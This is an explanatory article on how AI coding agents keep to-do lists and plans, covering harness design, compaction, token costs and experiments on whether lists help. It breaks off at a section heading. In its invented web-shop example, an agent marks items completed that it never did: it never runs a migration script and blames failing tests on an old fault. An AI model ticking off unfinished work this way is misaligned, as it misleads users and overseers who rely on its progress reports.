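# To-do lists and visible plans kept by AI agents: what they do for the agent and what they tell the user

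## How an agent's to-do list works

An AI agent's to-do list is a checklist that the agent writes at the start of a long task and updates as it works. Such lists are common in coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which take a request in ordinary language and then read files, edit code and run commands for minutes or hours with little supervision. Each item is marked as not started, in progress or done. The list serves as the agent's working memory of what remains and shows the user how the work is progressing. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic described both uses, managing tasks and displaying progress to users.

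### The loop, the harness and the context

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing between requests, so the text it receives must include whatever it needs to know about a task. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software sends the model the user's request and descriptions of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs a command. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The software executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which answers with the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message without a tool call. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines the agent as the worker that "reasons over context, uses tools, and completes a task".

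Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts tools, memory, permission boundaries and the loop itself among the harness's parts. It describes the harness as what turns a stateless model into an agent capable of long tasks. The harness matters for to-do lists mainly because it controls what text the model sees at each step.

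That text is the context, and it has a maximum length, which engineers measure in tokens (fragments of words). Every file the agent opens and every page of test output adds to it. When the context is nearly full, the harness compacts it by having a model summarize the session so far and replacing the older text with the summary. For Claude Sonnet 5, which has a context of one million tokens, Anthropic set the compaction point at about 967,000 tokens in August 2026. That is the length of several novels, but an agent working on a large codebase can reach it, and many models have much smaller contexts. The summary loses detail, but a list of six steps with their states is short enough to be kept intact. The harness can also store the list outside the context and put it back after compaction.

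In spring 2023 the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short program that kept a task list outside the model and repeatedly had the model carry out the first task, add new ones and reorder the list. The same year, Wang, Xu and colleagues described plan-and-solve prompting, which used only a prompt telling the model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step in the same answer.

### Items and their states

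In TodoWrite, the tool Claude Code long used to keep its to-do lists, each item has three fields, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Todo Lists* as of May 2026. `content` describes the task ("Run the tests"), `activeForm` is the wording displayed while the task is under way ("Running the tests"), and `status` is `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed`. An item is meant to start as pending, become in progress when the agent begins work on it, and become completed when the work has finished successfully. The agent ticks off an item by setting its status to completed.

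An agent doesn't make a to-do list for a small request. According to Anthropic, it usually makes one when a task takes three or more distinct actions, when a request contains several tasks, or when the user explicitly asks for a list.

Many designs allow only one item to be active at a time, so that users can see at a glance what the agent is doing. How strict the rule is can depend on where it is written. In *claude-agent 0.2.25*, an outside developer's toolkit for building agents on Anthropic's models, the description sent to the model requires exactly one active item, but the code returns an error for an update with two active items and accepts an update with none. Codex has a similar tool, `update_plan`, and forks of Codex, which are copies of its code that other developers alter and publish, have the same mismatch. The tool definition in *plan tool.rs* permits at most one active step,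 while the instructions to the model in *Initial planning tool* require exactly one until everything is finished.

### An example: a web shop changes its payment provider

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to move a web shop from one payment provider to another. The agent looks through the code briefly and writes a list of six items. The "client" in the second item is the code that sends the shop's requests to the provider.

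| Item | At the start | Midway | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the calls to the old provider | in progress | completed | completed |
| 2. Write the new client | pending | completed | completed |
| 3. Replace the calls | pending | in progress | completed |
| 4. Migrate stored customers | pending | pending | completed |
| 5. Run the tests | pending | pending | completed |
| 6. Update the documentation | pending | pending | in progress |

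Midway through the task, the agent has found 14 calls in nine files, written the new client, and started replacing the calls. The search results from item 1 are now far back in the context. If the harness compacts the session, the summary may lose some of the nine file names. The list still shows the first two items as done and item 3 as active, so the agent can tell that it should keep replacing calls rather than write the client again.

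At the same moment, the user's display shows 2 of 6 items done. The display counts items regardless of size, and moving the stored customers could take longer than the other five items together, so 2 of 6 may be far less than a third of the work. Near the end, the display shows 5 of 6.

### Four ways of keeping the list

With TodoWrite, the model sends the entire list at every change, and the harness replaces the old version with the new one. For the web shop, that takes at least seven calls: one to create the list with the first item active, five that each tick off an item and start the next, and one to tick off the last item. Each call contains all six items, so the model writes at least 42 entries in total. This repetition helps by putting the plan back at the end of the context just before the model acts. Builders call this recitation.

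Rewriting the list also makes it easy to lose an item. The code in *claude-agent 0.2.25* replaces the stored list with the new one without comparing them. Suppose the agent has finished three of six items and its next rewrite leaves out an unfinished one, "Migrate stored customers". A display that counts completed items against the length of the list then goes from 3 of 6 to 3 of 5, although the agent has done no more work.

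Claude Code's newer Task tools change one item at a time. `TaskCreate` adds an item, and the harness returns an identifier for it. `TaskUpdate` changes the item with that identifier. `TaskList` reads the list back into the context, and `TaskGet` reads back a single item. Items can also have a longer description, an owner, and links to other items that must come first, so in the example the agent could mark the tests as blocked until it has replaced the calls. To remove an item, the model sets its status to `deleted` in a call, which leaves a trace in the record. The web shop would need 18 calls, six to create the items and two more for each item, but every call is short. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an outside developer's log, the old method wasted tokens and risked losing data when several agents worked together. For example, if two agents each rewrite a shared list from their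 own copy, the later version erases the earlier agent's ticks.

Claude Code changed its default from TodoWrite to the Task tools in two stages during 2026. By 10 April, Anthropic's tool reference listed the Task tools as the default for interactive sessions, and TodoWrite for unattended runs and the Agent SDK, the kit developers use to build their own programs on top of Claude Code. The second stage came in mid-May. Anthropic still documented TodoWrite as the SDK's default on 15 May, and *Claude Code Digest* reported the switch on 19 May. *Todo-Listen*, the German edition of Anthropic's page, dates the switch to version 2.1.142 of Claude Code. Users can restore TodoWrite with a setting.

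The harness now also keeps its own records of the items on disk. According to *compat* (pufit, 2026), a note on adapting a chat program to the new tools, each session has a folder under `~/.claude/tasks/`.

A plan file is a document that the agent writes with its ordinary file-editing tools, and the user can open it, correct it or keep it under version control. It outlasts both the context and the session. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes a setup for Codex in which the project contains `PLANS.md` and an `AGENTS.md` file of standing instructions, including a rule on when to use a planning document. OpenAI notes that its name for these documents, "ExecPlan", is arbitrary and that Codex has not been trained on it, so the method relies only on written instructions. OpenAI also says that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from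 a single prompt. This is a vendor's report on its own product, and the length of a run does not show that the result was correct.

In the fourth design, the harness inserts the stored plan into the context automatically, before each step or after an event such as compaction, so the model doesn't have to make a call to read it. Anthropic's *Tools reference* suggests something similar when it mentions "reminders" that come with the list tools and take up context. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an article on a blog about Codex, says that the Codex harness refers to the plan in its prompts for compaction and for resuming a long-running goal, which gives the model a brief digest of its position without replaying the whole conversation. The article's finer technical points need some caution, because its sketch of a tool call changes a single step by number, while the definition in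 *plan tool.rs* has the model send a list of steps.

A harness can combine these designs, for example by updating items by identifier, saving them to disk and showing them to the model again at intervals.

### The newest models often work without a list

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.233 of Claude Code, which removed the list tools from the default set for its newer models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors). Anthropic says these models keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist, while the tools' definitions and reminders use up context. Since version 2.1.268, Anthropic has instead named the models that still have the tools by default (Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and anything older). Every other model lacks them unless the user asks for them.

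*Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026) compared one task with and without the list tools. Without them, the agent took five turns of its loop instead of seven, its output fell from 2,286 tokens to 1,373, and the cost fell by about a fifth, from $0.405 to $0.323. The agent no longer made ten calls that had only created or updated list items. One task is very little evidence, and Ishikawa, whose company resells Anthropic's products, did not report on the quality of the two results.

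Codex seems to have moved in the same direction. According to *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, OpenAI's developers switched the plan tool off by default on 31 August 2026. The article gives two reasons why a team might want it off. Where Codex also had access to an outside task tracker such as Jira, the model sometimes updated its own plan, sometimes the tracker and sometimes both, so the two stopped matching. And in automated runs nobody looks at the plan panel, so updating it wastes tokens.

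Anthropic's reason concerns the agent's memory, but the user's display disappears along with the tools. As Ishikawa notes, Claude then explains its plan in prose, and the user has no checklist to follow. Anthropic currently advises developers to turn the tools on only when an application reads the calls to log activity or draw a progress display. On that view, the list on a newer model is for whoever is watching. At least under the August rules, background sessions and Claude Code on the web were exceptions and kept the same tools on every model.

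### What a tick consists of

To tick off an item, the model writes a tool call that sets the item's status to `completed`. In *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a basic harness, the code then checks that each item has some text, that each status is one of the three permitted values and that no more than one item is active. If the list passes, the code stores it and returns "Todo list updated", followed by the items. It does not open a file or run a test to check whether the work was done.

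According to the description that this toolkit sends to the model, the model should tick an item only when it has fully accomplished it, and never while tests are failing or the implementation is partial. The instructions in *agcodex-core 0.1.0*, another fork of Codex, include a similar requirement that steps be "easy to verify as you go". Such instructions may well influence what the model writes, but the toolkit's code doesn't enforce them and accepts a tick even when it violates all of them.

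The sample progress display in Anthropic's examples for developers also shows the number of items marked `completed` out of the total, taking both numbers from the calls the model sent. Claude Code corrects some errors in the format of those calls. For example, if the model writes `task_id` where the tool expects `taskId`, Claude Code fixes the name before executing the call. Some systems require evidence before they accept an item as completed, but this requirement is an addition to the basic design.

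Suppose that in the web shop, the agent writes a script for item 4 to move the stored customer records but never runs it. At item 5, eleven tests fail, and the agent blames an old fault elsewhere. It ticks both items and starts on the documentation. The display shows 5 of 6, and the list is identical to the one from a run in which every record was moved and every test passed. To tell the two runs apart, the user has to open the trajectory, the full record of the agent's calls and their results, and check whether the agent ran the script.

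## Why builders give agents a to-do list

Agent builders mostly justify the to-do list as a help to the model, and mention its value as a display for the user second. They argue that an agent tends to drift on a long task, gradually departing from what the user asked for. Repeatedly rewriting the list is meant to keep the agent on task. The fullest accounts come from two companies, Manus and Anthropic, writing about their own products.

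### Recitation

Manus is a general-purpose agent that works in its own virtual computer. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025), co-founder and chief scientist of the company behind Manus, reports that a typical task takes about 50 tool calls. On complex tasks, Manus tends to create a file called `todo.md` and tick off items as it goes. Ji describes this as a deliberate way to steer the model's attention.

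His explanation is based on where text sits in the context. When the agent starts, the user's request comes directly before the model's first decision. If every tool call and its result add 1,000 tokens, about 39,000 tokens separate the request from the fortieth decision, and the text just before that decision is a tool result, such as a web page or an error message. Models also tend to use material in the middle of a long context less well than material at the beginning or end, which researchers call the "lost in the middle" effect. Rewriting `todo.md` puts the plan back at the end of the context, right before the model chooses its next action. This recitation works on any model without retraining.

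The argument seems stronger for the state of the work than for the request. The request stays near the beginning of the context, one of the two places where models use information best. Everything the agent has since found out and decided, including which items it has finished, ends up in the middle.

Recitation doesn't have to be constant. Lance Martin of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, described a less frequent version in an October 2025 webinar with Ji, which Zhang transcribed in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. LangChain's research agent writes a brief, stores it outside the context, and then searches. The harness can put the brief back at the end of the context when the agent is about to write its report.

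### A record outside the context

The second reason is that a plan saved as a file survives compaction. An agent can't know which of its observations will matter ten steps later, so Ji regards every irreversible summary as a risk. Manus therefore prefers to remove only what it can fetch again. It may drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file path. A saved plan fits this rule because the agent can reopen it after the harness has summarized everything else.

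Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude Code's to-do list, like a `NOTES.md` file, as notes that the agent writes outside its context and reads back later. In one example, an agent playing Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of game steps, such as how many levels a creature had gained towards a target of ten, along with maps and notes on which attacks worked. After the harness cleared the agent's context, the agent read its notes and carried on with in-game training that ran for hours.

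The same property lets a later session take over unfinished work. In the web shop example, a new session that opens the plan file on Tuesday can see that Monday's session replaced the calls to the old provider and started on the customer records. It also inherits Monday's mistakes. If the first session ticked an item without doing the work, nothing in the second session's context contradicts the tick.

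A structured summary can also provide these benefits. In Zhang's transcript, Ji says that Manus stopped asking the model for free-form summaries and gave it a form to fill in, with fields for the files it had changed, the user's goal and the point where work stopped. This summary contains much of what a to-do list would preserve.

### The attention budget

More generally, Anthropic says long contexts cause trouble because a model has a limited "attention budget", which every additional token uses up a little. Current models relate each token to every other token, so n tokens give n² pairs. A context of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 100,000 has ten billion. Anthropic adds that training data contains more short texts than long ones, so models are trained less on connections across a very long text. The result is "context rot", in which the model recalls any one token less accurately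 as the context grows.

The decline is gradual, and Anthropic says it occurs in all models, though less steeply in some. In the October 2025 webinar, Ji said it starts somewhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens for most models, including those that accept a million. Those figures describe models that are now a year old.

Anthropic advises giving the model the smallest set of tokens that makes the desired result likely. This favors keeping one short list over accumulating old copies. A single list of 150 tokens takes up 0.15% of a 100,000-token context. Fifty successive copies take up 7.5%, and 49 of them are out of date. Items marked completed in the latest copy still appear as pending in the early ones.

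### Measured causes of drift

Researchers have since measured some of what the builders describe, though in experiments without to-do lists. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated settings: household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left the rest of the context unchanged, and told the model it could ask the user a question. They collected ten responses per moment from each of five models.

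All five models often kept acting when the task was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 94.6% in the shop and 36.7% in the science setting. Its behaviour depended on whether the recent context suggested an obvious next move. In household states where it did, such as after the agent had picked up an object and walked to a cupboard, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% where a choice was still open. In one shopping run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, inferred that grey must be the right colour because it had clicked on grey a step earlier, and bought the curtains.

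Ji had noticed something similar in practice. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats an action because the context is full of similar ones. He addressed this by slightly varying the wording and format of the entries. A list rewritten in the same form at every step would, if anything, make the context more uniform.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause in training. They fine-tuned seven smaller open models on recorded runs that included the full task description. As training went on, the models generally gave less attention to the task description and more to the latest observation. A model can often predict the next recorded action from the current situation alone, so it can do well in this kind of training without using the task description.

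In a test directly relevant to recitation, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on examples that restate the task before choosing an action, then gave it situations where they had swapped the task for another. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording. Its attention to the task description still fell during training, and it kept taking actions that fit only the old task. So a model can restate its goal just before a decision and still not act on it. A small fine-tuned model restating its task differs considerably from a frontier agent keeping a plan, but the result weakens the idea that placing the goal just before the decision is enough to make a model follow it.

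In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta studied a related failure they call behavioral state decay, in which information is still in the transcript, and may even be in the context, but no longer influences what the agent does. In one of their simulated airline conversations, a customer claimed Gold status, but a tool result showed that the customer was an ordinary member. The agent later paid compensation based on the customer's claim.

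In one experiment, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, watched an agent's run, kept notes, and inserted a short reminder when it judged that one was needed. On 85 command-line tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37.6% to 45.9%, a gain of seven tasks. An agent also running on Opus 4.6 gained two tasks. On 278 customer-service conversations, the success rate rose by 6.8 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.6.

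The variant closest to a recited list showed the agent all the stored notes at every step. In a separate comparison on the customer-service tasks, it raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 55.0% to 58.6%, while selected reminders raised it to 61.2%. Selecting the relevant note therefore appears to matter. But a version in which Opus 4.6 kept no notes and only commented on the run reached 60.8%, so part of the benefit probably came from a stronger model's comments. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the average across the three service domains, where the full system reached 64.3% and that version reached 61.0%.

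### Second thoughts at Manus and Anthropic

By October 2025, Manus had given up the constantly rewritten file. In Zhang's transcript, Ji estimates aloud that in logs from March or April "maybe one third of the action is about updating the to-do list". Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a summary of lessons from the webinar, puts the waste at about 30% of tokens, not actions. The two shares could still be similar, because every action makes the model read its whole context again, and Manus reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes. If the updates are spread evenly over a run, a third of the actions would account for roughly a third of the tokens.

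Manus now has a separate planner agent, which the main agent calls like any other tool. According to Schmid, the planner returns a structured plan, and the harness inserts it into the context only when needed. Ji said that a separate agent can also review the work from an outside perspective and run on a different model. He added that `todo.md` "still works" and can produce good results, so the change was mainly about cost.

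The Claude Code team added a to-do list for a different reason. Thariq Shihipar, a member of the team, writes in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) that when Claude Code first launched, the team found that the model needed a list to keep it on track, so they provided TodoWrite. Claude still often lost track of what it had to do, so the team had the harness insert a reminder of the goal every five turns.

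With stronger models, the reminders became a problem. Claude treated the list as binding, even after it had found a reason to change course. Suppose the web shop agent discovers that the new provider imports customer records automatically. Item 4, "Migrate stored customers", is now unnecessary, but each reminder repeats it. Recitation increases the plan's influence on the next action, even when the plan is outdated.

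The other difficulty was that Claude Opus 4.5 had become much better at delegating parts of a task to subagents, but the team saw no good way for several agents to coordinate on one shared list. Anthropic says the list was meant to keep one model on track, while the Task tools that replaced it were meant to help agents communicate. Four months later, the company also removed the Task tools from the default set for its newest models.

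Both companies say this is part of a wider practice of removing supports as models improve. Ji said that Manus's biggest gains had come from simplifying its design, which it had reworked about five times in seven months. According to notes by the programmer Willison, the Claude Code team also cut 80% of the standing instructions it sends to the model. If the companies are right, whether recitation helps depends on the model, and evidence from 2025 may not apply to the models of late 2026.

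### What the rewriting costs

An agent that rewrites a 150-token list at each of 50 steps writes 150 × 50 = 7,500 tokens. Each request to the model includes everything still in the context, so if the harness leaves every old copy in place, the model reads the first copy at each of the 49 later steps, the second at 48 steps, and so on down to the forty-ninth, which it reads once. The total is 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 readings, or 150 × 1,225 = 183,750 tokens. If the harness shows only the current copy, there are 49 readings, or 7,350 tokens.

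If an agent keeps every copy of its to-do list, the amount it rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run of 100 steps would take 4,950 readings, or 742,500 tokens at 150 tokens per copy. A run twice as long would take about four times as many.

Caching reduces the price of this re-reading. A model has to process its input before it can write anything, and the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results for that part and charge less for it. In July 2025, Ji put the price of Claude Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they were read from the cache. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million read from the cache and $20 per million output tokens.

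The table below gives the cost of the example at Opus 5.5 prices. The last column assumes that the model reads each copy once at full price and from the cache after that, and excludes any fee for storing text in the cache.

| What the model does with the list | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 50 copies | 7,500 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Re-reads every old copy | 183,750 | $0.74 | $0.06 |
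| Reads only the current copy | 7,350 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

With caching, writing the list costs more than re-reading all the old copies, and deleting those copies can raise the bill. Ji explains that changing a single token makes the cache useless from that point on, which is why Manus only adds to the end of its context between compactions. If 20,000 tokens of tool results follow an old copy, deleting that copy means processing those tokens again at full price. This adds about $0.08, which is more than it costs to keep all the old copies for the whole run. A harness avoids the problem by placing the current list at the end of the context, where only new text follows it.

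The larger expense is often the extra turn. If a third of an agent's 50 actions only update the list, the model processes the entire context about 17 extra times. With an average context of 50,000 tokens, that is 850,000 tokens, which cost $0.17 even if all of them come from the cache. The user also waits for each call. An agent can avoid much of this by updating the list in the same turn as other work. In Ishikawa's comparison, the ten list calls added only two turns, so the agent evidently combined most of them with each other or with other work.

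### What testimony cannot show

Ji and Shihipar have seen far more runs than any outside researcher, and both report moving away from their own earlier designs, which makes their accounts more believable. But neither describes a comparison in which only the list changed. Manus reworked its whole system several times between March and October 2025 while its underlying models were also changing, and the Task tools replaced TodoWrite as Claude improved. Ji jokingly calls his team's manual trial and error "Stochastic Graduate Descent" and says that none of its lessons is a universal truth.

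In Zhang's transcript, Ji says that Manus evaluates its agent mainly by the stars users give to completed sessions, alongside automated tests and judgments by interns. A star rating applies to the whole session, so if users enjoy watching items get ticked off, a list could raise the ratings without improving the work.

The builders' explanation is also hard to separate from two others. An agent with a to-do list might do better because it keeps rewriting the plan at the end of its context, as Ji proposes. It might also do better because writing the plan once, at the start, made the model break the task into parts, in which case the later rewriting is wasted. Or the gain might come from the additional turns, which give the model more chances to notice a mistake. All three look the same in an ordinary session log. Telling them apart requires running the same model and harness on the same tasks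 with the list, without it, and with a plan that the agent writes once and never sees again.

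## Experiments that switch the list on and off

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same programming tasks with and without a to-do list, keeping the rest of the agent fixed. With the list, the weakest model solved almost twice as many tasks on the larger of two benchmarks. The other three models did about as well either way, but the list cut the cost of running the two strongest by about 30% on the larger benchmark. Smaller experiments with other kinds of lists and tasks had mixed results, and in one of them the list lowered the success rate.

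### Four models with and without a list

The list in this harness resembles the one in Codex, and its tool has the same name, `update_plan`. The agent gets instructions for keeping a plan in the system prompt, and a reminder in the first turn to write one before doing anything else. At each later turn, the harness adds the current plan to the model's input and keeps no old copies, so this form of recitation adds few tokens. For the runs without a list, Fan and colleagues removed the tool, the instructions and the reminders. These agents still had some guidance, because the prompt included instructions to explore the files, read them before editing, run tests where appropriate and finish with a summary.

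Three of the models are from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The fourth is Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. The agents worked on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on complete command-line jobs.

| Model and benchmark | Solved without list | Solved with list | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
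|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B, SWE-bench | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron 120B, SWE-bench | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron 550B, SWE-bench | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral, SWE-bench | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Nemotron 30B, Terminal-Bench | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron 120B, Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron 550B, Terminal-Bench | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
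| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

Only the smallest model's rise on SWE-bench, from 13.6% to 25.2%, is statistically significant. It solved 126 of the 500 tasks instead of 68. On Terminal-Bench, it solved four more tasks. The two strongest models solved ten and two fewer tasks on SWE-bench.

Other parts of the harness sometimes mattered much more. When Fan and colleagues took away the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a command line, Mistral's success rate on SWE-bench fell from 68.6% to 45.4%.

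### Where the runs stop

To find out why the list had such different effects, Fan and colleagues used a language model to label each turn of each run by the kind of work done, such as locating the fault, fixing it or verifying the fix. Without a list, half of the smallest model's SWE-bench runs ended within five turns, and 68.6% of all its runs ended before the model had edited any files. With the list, the median run lasted 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%.

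The list seems to have led to more attempts, with no sign that they were better. Without the list, the smallest model made an edit in about 157 runs and solved 68 tasks, or 43% of the runs with an edit. With the list, it made an edit in about 361 runs and solved 126 tasks, or 35%. The extra attempts were probably on harder tasks, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the list made the edits worse. The results suggest that the list helped mainly by keeping the agent from giving up, presumably because unfinished items at the end of the context make the model less likely to write the closing message that ends a run.

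The 120-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation. With the list, 24.4% of its runs ended without an edit, up from 15.6%, or about 44 more runs. Its success rate fell by 2.6 percentage points and its cost rose by about a third. So a list doesn't reliably keep a middling model working, and its effect doesn't change smoothly from weak models to strong ones.

The two strongest models almost always made an edit, with or without a list. But the median SWE-bench run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because the agents spent fewer turns checking fixes they had already made.

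On Terminal-Bench, the list lengthened some runs that would have ended early and shortened some very long ones. For the 120-billion-parameter model, shortening the very long runs had the larger effect, and the cost fell by about a quarter. For the smallest model, the cost rose by 75%.

Ishikawa's single-task comparison, in which the agent with list tools cost more, therefore doesn't predict costs on longer tasks. Updating a list uses tokens on every task, but on a long task a strong model may save more tokens than that by stopping sooner.

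### Is less checking a saving or a risk?

Fan and colleagues call the missing checks redundant. Their results mostly support this, because the two strongest models took about a quarter fewer turns on SWE-bench and solved nearly as many tasks. For the largest Nemotron model, the cost per solved task fell from $4.88 to $3.54.

The list may have lowered the success rate of the three larger models, though. Each was tested on both benchmarks, which gives six comparisons. With the list, the success rate fell in five of them and stayed the same in the sixth. Each fall is small enough to be chance, but if the list had no effect on success, some of the rates would probably have risen.

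If the fall for the largest Nemotron is real, the list saved $490 over 500 tasks but lost ten correct fixes, which is $49 saved per lost fix. A programmer could easily spend more than $49 worth of time finding and repairing a faulty change. For Mistral, the list saved $755 and lost two fixes, a much better trade-off.

Benchmark scores also understate the value of checking. SWE-bench uses tests to judge whether a fix is correct, so an unchecked fix that happens to be right gets full marks. The user of a coding agent usually has no such tests and relies on the agent's own test results to decide whether to trust the work. If the web shop agent stops after one test run instead of four, the display shows the same ticks, but the trajectory contains less evidence for them.

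It isn't clear why the list leads the agent to stop earlier. The model may treat the last tick as a signal that it has finished. If so, the saving depends on whether the agent ticks items only after doing the work, and this experiment didn't measure that.

### How far one run can mislead

The study has several limits. Each agent attempted each task once, with one plan tool design and one context setting. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects. None of the models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose agents most users of to-do lists will have seen. Fan and colleagues also note that model size is an imperfect measure of capability.

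The single run matters because results can change between identical runs. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that replaced task descriptions with "xxxx", had four other models attempt 497 of the same SWE-bench tasks three times each under identical instructions. GPT-5 mini got the same result all three times on 401 tasks, but its results varied on the other 19%. For DeepSeek-R1, the least consistent model, results varied on 42% of tasks. The differences between identical runs were sometimes statistically significant.

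Fan and colleagues reduced the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next token, though this rarely makes long agent runs fully repeatable. A gap of two or ten tasks out of 500 could easily reverse in a second run. A gap of 58 tasks, for a model that solved only 68 without the list, is much harder to attribute to chance, and the change in the length of its runs makes a real effect even more plausible.

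### Claude Haiku on logic puzzles

In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) tested a tool very similar to Claude Code's TodoWrite. His agent does constraint programming, in which the programmer states the rules a solution must obey and a separate program, the solver, searches for one. The agent receives a problem in ordinary language, writes the rules in Python, runs the solver and revises its code based on the result.

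With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in the benchmark in every run, so a list could not raise its score. Szeider therefore used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 problems that Sonnet had solved quickly and 20 that had taken it longer. Haiku attempted each problem three times with the list and three times without.

On the easy problems, the agent succeeded in 59 of 60 runs without the list and in all 60 with the list. Average token use rose by 191%, from 15,000 to 44,000, and average time rose from 18 seconds to 38. On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45 with the list. Token use rose by only about 41%, because those runs were already longer without the list.

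Nine of the 40 problems account for all the changes in success. The token figures below are averages per run.

| Problem | Successes without list | Successes with list | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossfig | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1,986,000 | 1,592,000 |
| Sports | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 112,000 | 712,000 |
| Progressive | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 201,000 | 730,000 |
| Clock trip (easy) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 17,000 | 87,000 |
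| Basketball | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 752,000 | 181,000 |
| Crew | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 80,000 | 137,000 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 62,000 | 286,000 |
| Crypta | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 43,000 | 297,000 |
| Mario | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 243,000 | 291,000 |

The agent seems to have failed in more than one way. The basketball problem is to schedule a season under nine kinds of constraint, such as rival pairings and patterns of home and away games. Haiku used a quarter as many tokens with the list as without it and got the problem wrong every time, apparently because it stopped too early. On the wolf, goat and cabbage problem, the old puzzle about a farmer with a small boat, Haiku used more than four times as many tokens with the list and still failed. Szeider suggests that keeping the list sometimes distracts the agent from the problem. He now leaves the tool off by default.

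The evidence that the list does harm is weaker than the totals suggest. The list helped on four problems and hurt on five. Three problems account for nine of the eleven lost successes, and three attempts are too few to measure how hard a problem is. In Szeider's separate comparison of six models, Haiku solved the basketball problem only once in three runs, and he doesn't describe that comparison as using the list. If Haiku's normal success rate on this problem is well below three in three, part of the apparent harm comes from good luck in the runs without the list.

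The increase in token use is much more certain, since it appeared on every easy problem. This harness never compacts the context, so every old copy of the list stays in it. Most of the easy problems also took Haiku under half a minute without a list, so there was little for the agent to forget.

### Plans that take in test results

The other two experiments used longer plans and more complicated tasks. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, built a system that develops software in repeated rounds. In each round, a planner writes a document describing the next small improvement, a developer implements it, and a tester examines the result. All three are separate runs of the same agent, so the developer works from a plan it did not write. The document, which is more a plan file than a checklist, lists a few related tasks, the existing features that must keep working, and observable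 conditions that show whether the improvement is finished.

Yan and colleagues tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 45 tasks that each require building a complete, playable game. The benchmark scores each game from 0 to 100 on its mechanics, content and visuals, and gives zero to a game that doesn't run. After three rounds, the full system scored 71.52. It scored 63.39 when it kept the planner's first document for all three rounds, and 65.23 when the planner wrote a new document each round but couldn't see the earlier test results.

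Updating the plan raised the score by about eight points, and most of that gain came from the new information in the updates. In this system the developer gets test results only through the plan, so freezing the plan also keeps the developer from seeing what the tester found. Comparing the two reduced versions separates these effects. Writing a new plan without test results scored 1.8 points higher than keeping the frozen one, and giving the planner the test results added another 6.3.

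The frozen plan was also an unusually bad one to keep, because each document covers a single small improvement. By the second round, the developer was working from instructions for something it had already built. Even so, this version scored higher than the 58.24 reached by an ordinary Codex agent that Yan and colleagues simply told to continue for two more passes. None of the versions removed planning altogether, so the experiment measures how much an outdated plan hurts performance but doesn't directly test whether the agent needs a plan.

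The full system used 8.41 million tokens per game, compared with 7.56 million with the frozen plan. Yan and colleagues report that each reduced version scored below the full system on all 45 tasks, which is surprisingly uniform given how much agents' results usually vary from run to run.

### A checklist of requirements

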